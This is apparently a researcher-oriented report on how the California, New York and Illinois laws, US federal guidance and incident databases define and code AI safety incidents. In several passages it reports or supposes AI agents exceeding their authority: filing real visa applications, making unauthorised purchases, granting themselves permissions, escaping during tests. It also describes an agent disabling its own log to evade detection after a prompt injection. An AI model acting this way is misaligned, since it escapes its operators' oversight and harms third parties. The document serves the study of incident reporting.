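Some summaries published by lawyers and policy experts differ from the reporting definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the duty to report to Cal OES using the Labor Code's phrase "loss of control of a foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes loss of control that results in "major property damage", which neither final definition lists under loss of control. A coder who worked from either summary would mark some events as reportable that are not, so a coding manual should reproduce the text of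 section 22757.11(d).

### How the wording changed

SB 53 had a predecessor. The legislature passed SB 1047, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, in 2024. Its term was "artificial intelligence safety incident", and it covered an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes. The increase had to come about in one of four ways:

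- a model acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- somebody stole, leaked or gained unauthorised access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- somebody used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

An incident would have counted even if nobody was injured. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General after learning of the incident or of facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

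Newsom vetoed the bill. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He did not object to the definition of an incident in those passages, and he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The working group he then convened recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users.

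The July 2025 draft of SB 53 followed that advice with a broad definition, which is recorded in *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis for the 16 July hearing. Legislators narrowed the definition in amendments of 5 September.

| | July 2025 draft | Final text, reporting | Final text, whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Foundation models | Frontier models | Foundation models |
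| Unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, weights | Always | Only with death or bodily injury | Only with death, bodily injury, or property damage or loss |
| Loss of control | Only with death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only with death or bodily injury | Only with death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | No further risk condition | Only with materially increased catastrophic risk | Only with materially increased catastrophic risk |
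| Casualties in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people |

The lower casualty figure made the final text broader, but other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk made it narrower. The July draft included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so a string of related thefts could have added up to $1 billion, whereas the final text requires a single incident. The draft also covered models that "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, so it would have covered the case of the gang that directed its model step by step.

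### Arguments over the narrower text

In its September analysis, the committee presents the changes as a response to opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law was weaker after technology industry lobbying. Opponents of AI regulation argued more generally that there was too little evidence of danger and that early rules could stifle innovation.

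The narrower text also has practical advantages. Read literally, the July draft would have required a report whenever an employee opened a weights file without permission, even if the file never left the company. It would have covered any trick a model used to evade its developer's monitoring, however trivial the task. A death or an injury is easier to establish than an increase in risk. SB 1047's definition would have caught dangerous events earlier, but a company applying it would have had to make the same uncertain judgement about risk that the deception clause now requires.

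Still, the narrower text fits poorly with legislators' reasons for requiring reports. Their findings in the act describe incident reports as a way to promptly inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and the committee hoped that reporting would help identify and mitigate potential harms before they became catastrophes. Clauses that apply only after a death or injury can do little of that. The weights clause is probably the clearest loss, because the theft of a frontier model is a discrete event that a company can verify, and the state could respond before anybody is hurt. The legislature could have excluded the curious employee by limiting the clause to weights that leave the developer's control.

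Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and mandatory measures against loss of control. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong and worked hard with Newsom on a bill the governor would sign, though he regards the work as unfinished.

### What a report contains and when it is due

The reporting mechanism must include four items:

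1. the date of the critical safety incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as one;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The second item is the most useful for comparing incidents, because it requires the company to say why the event meets the definition. None of the nine items in the EU's Code covers this. The California list is otherwise much shorter, with no separate item for the model, the victims, the causes or the company's response, although the statement may mention them. Like the Code's list, it omits the date the company discovered the incident.

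A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The act does not require developers to report suspected incidents, unlike the Code, which requires a report when it is reasonably likely that a model led to the harm. A developer may amend its report if it learns more later.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the committee's analysis, the developer must still send Cal OES its own report within the 15 days. But the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. If one of Tessel's models escaped its control and began to interfere with a hospital's equipment, the loss-of-control clause would not apply until a patient was injured. Before then, the act would require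 Tessel to notify the authorities only if the model had also deceived it in the way described in the deception clause.

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. Officials must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report critical safety incidents that involve models below the threshold.

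A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section does not apply to them. Cal OES may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter.

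Cal OES may still learn of dangerous events that don't meet the definition, because large frontier developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If Tessel were a large frontier developer, its summary might mention the edited log, but only if its assessment covered the episode.

### Who can read the reports

Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot get them through records requests. The legislature said that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

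The public may see some totals for critical safety incidents. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a register of agency reports, Cal OES's first annual report to the legislature on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027. The report must contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and nothing that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

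These totals will be hard to compare with a public database. The report covers incidents that officials have reviewed, which can include public submissions, so the total may differ from the number of company reports. Even if the total is only two, anonymisation could prevent anyone from matching either incident to an entry in the AIID. A total of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing met the definition, or that companies failed to report.

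### Proposals to widen the definition

Pressure to amend SB 53 grew after the Hugging Face breach. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November. Jefferson Public Radio reported that he wanted advice on extending the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like those that summer.

The state published the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), says only that the state should expand incident reporting. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Wiblin, who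 supports the plan and would go further, gives the fullest account of the change to the definition in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. By his account, companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody.

This would close the largest gap in the current definition, but it would also remove the element that is easiest to check. Whether an incident qualified would then depend on the undefined phrase "loss of control". Brightwater's agent might require a report even if the customer had never taken a tablet, and so might any coding agent that ignored an instruction. A bill would need to define whose control matters and how much of it a person must lose. With the shorter deadline, companies would also file more reports before they knew the facts, so later amendments would matter more.

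*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing SB 53, argues that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This review does not cover "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk", so the legislature would have to change those definitions on its own initiative.

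The recommendations were not yet law on 7 December 2026, when the legislature was due to return and members could first propose new bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), and Wiblin notes that incident reporting was among the parts Becerra welcomed. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure could take effect on signature but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. Unless a new law expressly applies retroactively, coders should judge 2026 incidents by the four clauses as enacted in 2025.

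## How do New York, Illinois and US federal guidance define such events?

New York and Illinois have adopted California's four-clause definition of a critical safety incident, but they give companies 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. Voluntary guidance from US federal agencies in October 2026 instead describes an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, whether or not anyone suffers harm.

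### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. It required large AI companies to report "safety incidents". These could include breaches by outside attackers or alarming behaviour from the models themselves, according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, and neither example requires an injury.

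Governor Kathy Hochul proposed terms closer to California's, with a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. Under the compromise described in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), legislators would rewrite most of the act in 2026, largely in California's language, but companies would have to report within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. The deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

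An amendment repealed the 2025 text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new text has the same four clauses as California's law. Unauthorised access to, theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same condition applies to loss of control. The other two clauses cover "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and deception of the developer that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", with California's exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

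New York's definition of catastrophic risk and its threshold of 10^26 operations also match California's, so the doubts about California's text also apply to New York's. The New York act doesn't define "loss of control" either, and a New York court need not read the phrase as a California court does. A coder should therefore record a separate judgement for each state, even though the words are the same.

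The reporting duty begins at a different point in New York. The New York State Legislature's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

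Suppose a thief copies the weights of a Tessel frontier model and uses them to plan a poisoning that puts several people in hospital. On 1 June the police tell Tessel that they have found what looks like its model on the suspect's laptop, along with the plan. On 10 June Tessel's engineers confirm the match. New York would probably require Tessel to report the incident by 4 June. In California, Tessel could argue that it discovered the incident only on 10 June and so had until 25 June to report it.

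A short reporting deadline also doesn't speed up detection. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay of about two months. Even if the tip had met New York's definition, the 72 hours would have started only in late September.

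New York also follows California on the four items in a report, the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and the exemption of reports from the public records law. But New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State", and it exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, whereas California's maximum stays at $1 million.

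*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) still describes the older text of the act, which defined frontier models partly by training cost and required regular audits. The amended act uses computation alone and requires no such audits. The paper's main criticism, that a threshold based on training computation ignores an agent's autonomy, tools and deployment setting, still applies. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If the model behind such a worm fell below 10^26 operations, the worm could not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, whatever injuries it caused. Developers also can't easily observe what happens to models whose weights anyone can download, so Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to other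 companies in the supply chain.

### Illinois' SB 315

Capitol News Illinois reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which legislators modelled on the California and New York bills. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is called, repeats the four clauses and the definition of catastrophic risk. Its differences lie in the procedure:

- The 72 hours run from reasonable belief alone, without New York's alternative of a formal determination.
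- The developer must report to two recipients, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is one body, and the Attorney General.
- The reporting mechanism has a place for whether the incident involved internal use, but the list of what a developer's own report must include omits it.
- As in California, the act encourages developers to report incidents that involve models below the threshold. New York's reporting section has no such line.

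Illinois uses one definition for both reporting and whistleblower protection, so it has no counterpart to the wider definition in California's Labor Code. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028 and to publish a redacted copy. The auditor must check, among other things, whether the company follows its own framework for "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". The published audit might therefore reveal something about an incident that the confidential report would not.

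The act sets a start date of 1 January 2027 for registration and 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits. The reporting section has no date of its own, so the duty to report starts when the act as a whole takes effect.

From then on, a single death could produce reports in all three states, because none of the definitions depends on where the victim was. Each state will publish anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Adding these totals together could count the same event more than once, and outsiders will have no way to remove the duplicates.

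### The federal definition: what the agent did

Three US agencies issued the guidance on 16 October 2026: NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). It sets out ten key practices for managing incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence", as MeriTalk notes, so the agencies' full term for a control incident is "SI control incident". National Law Review gives the definition, which breaks down into four elements:

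1. one or more AI agents took significant actions;
2. neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" had directed those actions;
3. the actions compromised policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
4. the operator had imposed these to define the intended scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.

Harm isn't among them. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer thinks the episode looks much like a control incident. It would fall well short of any injury clause in the state laws.

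The second element excludes actions that an attacker directed. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that an agent will read. If a customer's email to Brightwater contained a hidden command to double a dose and the agent obeyed, the agencies would treat the action as instructed. The same applies to a model with a deliberately planted backdoor. If the agent doubled the dose without such a command, the event could be a control incident. The patient's injury and the newspaper story might be identical in both cases, so a coder can't decide this element without knowing what the agent read.

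Cases that mix instructed and uninstructed actions are harder. Suppose the hidden command told the agent only to reveal a customer's address, and the agent then switched off its own log to avoid detection. The attacker directed only the first action, so the second could still count under the definition's wording if it was significant. A coder would have to judge the two actions separately. The EU's definition and California's loss-of-control clause don't distinguish between instructed and uninstructed actions in this way.

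The definition also has no exception for tests. The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents with "reduced safeguards", which developers often run in such tests. Whether an escape counts seems to depend on whether the task called for it. An agent that breaks out during a test of its programming skills does so uninstructed, unlike one that testers told to try to escape.

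### How it differs from a cybersecurity incident

The agencies contrast a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or the information in it is the target. Federal law already defines "cybersecurity incident". One event can be both, as these invented cases show.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
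| An intruder copies the weights of a Tessel model | Yes | No: no agent acted |
| A hidden command makes Brightwater's agent leak customer records | Yes | No: an attacker directed it |
| The agent, without instructions, breaks into a supplier's server | Yes | Yes |
| The agent, without instructions, spends €40,000 on stock it had no authority to buy | Probably not | Yes, if the spending is significant |

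The last case resembles one of the agencies' examples, an unauthorised financial transaction. Their other examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised use of physical machinery.

NIST had made the same distinction a few months earlier. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), from NIST's May workshop, lists several roles AI can play in an incident and marks only "victim or target" as fitting the working definition of a cybersecurity incident. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident response guide, with one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadline.

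The agencies define control near misses separately. If Brightwater's agent tried to give itself permission to change doses and the software blocked the attempt, the event was probably a near miss because it carried a foreseeable risk of an incident.

The agencies recommend that companies first make any legally required reports, then voluntarily share information on control incidents and near misses with two federal centres, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. National Law Review notes that the guidance is expressly not legal advice, but expects it to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. It also expects the definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires.

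Federal guidance can also become binding under state law. Like Cal OES, New York's office may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, including a guidance document. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to meet the standard violates the state act. The October guidance is a poor candidate because sharing under it is voluntary and has no deadline. It is a worse candidate in Illinois, where the federal standard must also require independent audits.

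Firmer federal rules may follow. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told developers they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The process would cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which users get around a model's safeguards. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's big AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

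### Should companies have to report near misses?

None of the regimes described so far requires companies to report near misses as such. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends that mandatory reporting include them. Kara's main example is the Hugging Face breach, which California officials judged to be outside their law. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Kara adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. He also recommends extending reporting to training, evaluation and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses.

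British MPs reached a similar conclusion two months later. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards and has a section on mandatory incident reporting. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* describes this gap as the lack of mandatory reporting of "incidents and near misses". The committee wants legislation in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator with power to pause high-risk training. The government has been less specific. According to Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wants an international agreement under which developers would "swiftly report incidents", but he didn't list near misses among the areas it would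 cover.

One argument against such a duty is that it would produce too many reports. Suppose Tessel's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one of every 100,000 tasks, a control blocks something the agent should not have tried. That is ten near misses a day, or 3,650 a year, from one company. Most would probably be uninteresting, and officials who had to read them all might overlook an important one.

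The Hugging Face breach was a near miss by California's standard, because control failed and nobody was injured, but under the federal definition it looks like a full control incident. A duty to report events like this would produce far fewer reports than a duty to report every blocked attempt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers mandatory thresholds alongside voluntary channels. On that model, a legislature could require reports of significant control failures and leave blocked attempts to the voluntary federal channel. This would address most of the objection about the volume of reports while still covering Kara's main example.

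Vagueness is harder to fix. A company can check whether somebody died, but to identify a near miss it must judge what could foreseeably have happened, and two careful engineers may disagree. The Future Society (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of an AI incident among the main findings of a 2025 roundtable in Athens, and near misses add a second uncertain judgement. Another of the British committee's ten gaps is the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm, and until ministers define that harm, nobody can reliably identify a near miss.

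Companies also worry about how others will use their reports. A near miss usually has no victim to sue, but if the same fault later injures somebody, the report could show that the company knew about it. New York and Illinois exempt reports from public records requests, but nothing in their reporting sections prevents a state from using a report against the company that filed it. Illinois reports go straight to the Attorney General, who sues for penalties, and the New York office that receives reports must consider passing them to that state's Attorney General. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. National Law Review notes that the federal guidance does not address legal privilege, and advises companies to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate.

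Kara recommends piloting "safe harbor" arrangements to protect companies that report early and candidly. Some such protection is probably necessary, because regulators can't easily detect a near miss that a company doesn't report. But if it also covered negligence, a company could escape the consequences of a known fault by reporting it without fixing it. Kara also recommends requiring developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that they make them, which would address this risk.

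### The regimes compared

The table describes each regime as of December 2026, except New York's act, which is shown as it will apply from January 2027. "Near misses" are events that fall short of the relevant regime's definition.

| Regime | Harm required | Model covered | Exclusion of tests | Near misses | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | High-risk AI systems | None in the definition | Not reportable | 2, 10 or 15 days, by outcome | National market surveillance authority; AI Office for some systems |
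| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | As above; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | General-purpose models with systemic risk | None in the definition | Not reportable alone; related patterns go into a full incident report | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Death or bodily injury for weights and loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; none for deception | Frontier models (over 10^26 operations) | Deception clause only, for evaluations designed to elicit it | Not reportable | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
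| New York, RAISE Act | As California | As California, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Not reportable | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As California | As California | As California | Not reportable | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | State emergency management agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour notice |
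| US federal guidance (voluntary) | None | AI agents, mainly highly capable ones in training or evaluation | None, but actions the operator directed don't count | Defined separately; companies may share them | None | NIST and NSA centres |

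## Which fields do the public databases use?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) keeps only a short record of each incident. Most of its information about the type, cause and severity of harm is in classifications that other groups have added. These groups worked at different times, used different definitions and classified different numbers of incidents. The OECD and a repository called AIAAIC collect incidents separately and use their own fields.

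### The AIID's own record

The second version of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), dated 1 October 2026, sets out the current rules. Under these rules, a report is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing. An incident is the editors' own summary of an event, and several reports can support it.

Editors admit an event as an incident if they can answer yes to five questions:

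1. Did something specific happen, as opposed to a general trend or risk?
2. Was an AI system involved, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the system help to cause the harm?
4. Did somebody or something suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, editors consider whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI does not have to be the main cause or to have malfunctioned. For example, fraud using a cloned voice counts even though the cloning tool worked as designed.

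The threshold for harm is low. A court filing that a law firm later corrected can qualify, and so can an unjustified account suspension. But editors normally leave out service outages, however many users complain, and errors confined to a test environment. They can separately record a danger that has not yet led to an event as an "issue". A paper showing that hackers could trick a type of model is an issue until somebody tries the attack on a real target. The incident counts would therefore usually omit an agent that misbehaved inside a developer's test environment without affecting anything outside it.

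The rule on near harm is narrower than the AIID's one-line definition suggests, because something outside the system must have prevented the harm. If a robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event is usually not a near harm, but it is if a worker has to cut the power. The Brightwater event would be a near harm if a pharmacist happened to notice the wrong tablets at the counter, but not if software blocked the unapproved dose.

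The case is less clear if the pharmacist caught the error at the approval step that Brightwater's own process required. Atherton and McGregor allow an AI system to include human operators and organisational workflows, so an editor could treat the approval step as a built-in safeguard that worked. Another editor could treat the pharmacist as an outsider who prevented an injury. The first reading seems closer to the text, and it would exclude many errors that human review catches.

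The record has eight fields. Atherton and McGregor illustrate several of them with a real case, in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors. The record below combines their examples.

| Field | What editors enter | Sullivan & Cromwell case |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A short headline in the past tense | Sullivan & Cromwell's Emergency Bankruptcy Motion in In re Prince Global Holdings … Contained AI-Generated Legal Errors |
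| Incident date | The day of the event, if known | 9 April 2026 |
| Description | One neutral paragraph of about 500 characters | On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion contained errors generated by AI, which burdened the court and the parties. |
| Alleged developer | Whoever built or supplied the AI | Blank, unless a source identifies the tool's maker |
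| Alleged deployer | Whoever used or operated it | Sullivan & Cromwell LLP; Law firms |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | People, groups or institutions | Parties in the Prince Global case; Parties to legal proceedings; the bankruptcy court; Courts |
| Implicated systems | Products, models and types of system | Generative AI systems; AI-assisted legal drafting systems |
| Editor's note | Optional remarks on doubtful choices | AI involvement is attributed to the source; the model has not been publicly identified |

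Three entries are less certain than the others. The description follows Atherton and McGregor's template because they give no text for this case. The date comes from their example of good evidence, where they mention a defective motion filed that day but do not name the case. The editor's note is their standard wording for an unidentified model.

Editors deliberately pair a specific name, which makes the record precise, with a general class such as "Law firms", which lets researchers find comparable cases. They draw both from a shared list that they extend as new cases arrive, so the fields have no fixed set of permitted values. If a source doesn't name the developer, editors may enter a class such as "Generative AI developers", but they may not guess the company.

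None of the eight fields is dedicated to the type of harm, its size, its cause or the country, so a researcher has to get those from the description or the attached reports.

If nobody knows when an event happened, editors record the date harm first occurred. If that is also unknown, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, or as a last resort the date of the article. An incident dated March may therefore have happened the previous year.

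The totals are also not a simple count of events, because editors may create one record for a campaign of deepfake scams and another for a single victim within it, if both are useful to researchers. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news. They also advise researchers to note the date they exported the data, because editors merge and rename entries.

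### Classifications attached to the AIID

**The CSET harm taxonomy.** The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built the most detailed classification of harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as an entity experiencing harm, or a reasonable chance of harm, that can be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. A harm does not qualify merely because AI was part of the larger system that caused it.

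CSET's definition is stricter than the AI Incident Database's, and some of the database's incidents don't meet it. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 82 incidents in the information and communication sector, of which 59 met CSET's definition, and 15 in health and social work, of which 7 did.

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or a lost salary, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering or a damaged reputation. They do so because observers agree more easily on whether a tangible harm occurred. They also distinguish a "harm event", in which harm definitely occurred, from a "harm issue", in which it did not but reasonably could have. A near miss is a harm issue in which the danger was imminent.

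Perset and colleagues at the OECD counted 70 criteria in the taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines the fields, including these:

| What the field records | Values |
|---|---|
| Whether an AI system was involved | Yes, no or maybe |
| Whether its behaviour can be clearly linked to the outcome | Yes, no or maybe |
| Tangible harm | Whether it occurred, was imminent, or was possible but not imminent |
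| Deaths and injuries | Two separate numbers |
| Intangible harm of special interest | Separate fields for harmful content, breaches of rights, and discrimination on a protected characteristic |
| Critical infrastructure | The sectors affected, if any |
| Autonomy | 1 for no simultaneous human oversight, 2 for a human who can override the system, 3 for a human who makes the decision |
| Purpose | Whether somebody designed the AI to do harm, and whether this was the harm they intended |
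| Tests and demonstrations | Four questions, on whether developers or users ran a test, in controlled or operational conditions |

The number of injuries includes every injury, regardless of severity. In the codebook's example, a lost limb and a scraped elbow each count as one injury. Brightwater's customer, who spent nine days in hospital, would count as one. The first edition of the taxonomy, described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, had a field for the overall severity of harm. The second edition has none, and Hoffmann and Frase left severity to a future version of the framework.

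Two people coded each incident independently, others reviewed their work, and CSET then checked a random selection. CSET applied the taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Anyone who wants CSET's categories for a newer incident has to code it themselves.

The **Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** scheme describes why a system failed. Its coders record the system's goal (such as face recognition), its technology (such as a particular kind of neural network) and the technical cause of the failure. They mark each value as "known" if it almost certainly applies, or "potential" if it probably does. Goal, technology and cause each have six fields, which hold the value, supporting passages from the reports and a written explanation at each level of confidence, so the scheme has 18 fields in total.

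This lets a coder record an informed guess without presenting it as fact. For example, newspapers are unlikely to describe the architecture of Tessel's model, but a coder could mark "Transformer", the design behind most language models, as a potential technology and explain why.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists Nikiforos Pittaras as the scheme's maintainer. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24), and chatbots (18). The most common known failure, with 68 incidents, is "generalization failure", in which a system performs poorly in conditions unlike those in its training data.

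**The MIT taxonomies.** The AIID also displays two classifications from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The causal taxonomy has three fields:

- the entity that caused the harm: an AI, a human or something else;
- intention: whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal;
- timing: before or after deployment, with a third value for unclear cases.

The domain taxonomy sorts incidents by subject into seven domains, which the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page divides into 23 subdomains. Coders have classified 988 incidents this way and recorded 699 of them as caused by an AI and 281 as caused by a human.

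| Domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |
| The other two (human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms) | 40 |

Few of the recorded incidents fall in the gravest subdomains. Fraud and scams account for 193 of the 283 misuse incidents, and disinformation and surveillance for another 84. That leaves six for the subdomain of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, if each incident has one code. In the safety domain, 253 of the 261 incidents are in "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that don't work reliably. The other four subdomains, including dangerous capabilities and an AI that pursues its own goals, account for the remaining eight.

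The timing field separates internal use from use by customers by defining a product as deployed once end users have it, "rather than just" its developers. On that reading, a company whose staff rely on their own unreleased model every day has not deployed it, so an accident there would count as pre-deployment. Only 22 of the 988 incidents are marked pre-deployment. The low count probably reflects both how often such incidents occur and how rarely journalists learn of events inside companies.

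### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

The MIT tracker uses a large language model (LLM) instead of human coders to apply the same taxonomies to more of the AIID's records and to add severity ratings. The idea came from Mylius (2025), who built a tool that reads the AIID's raw reports and assigns a value to each field (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The company Arcola AI now runs the system, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

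Each incident is classified by severity, risk level under the EU AI Act, causes, domain and subdomain. The risk level is one of the Act's regulatory tiers, such as "high risk" or "unacceptable", and does not indicate whether the event was a serious incident.

The severity scale has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page. Ten of the categories come from CSET's taxonomy. The project added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can have a high rating in several categories, so category totals overlap.

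"Negligible" covers both a trivial harm and no reported harm of that type, so a "negligible" rating for financial loss at Brightwater could mean either that the customer lost a small sum or that no loss was reported. The scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it doesn't measure harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

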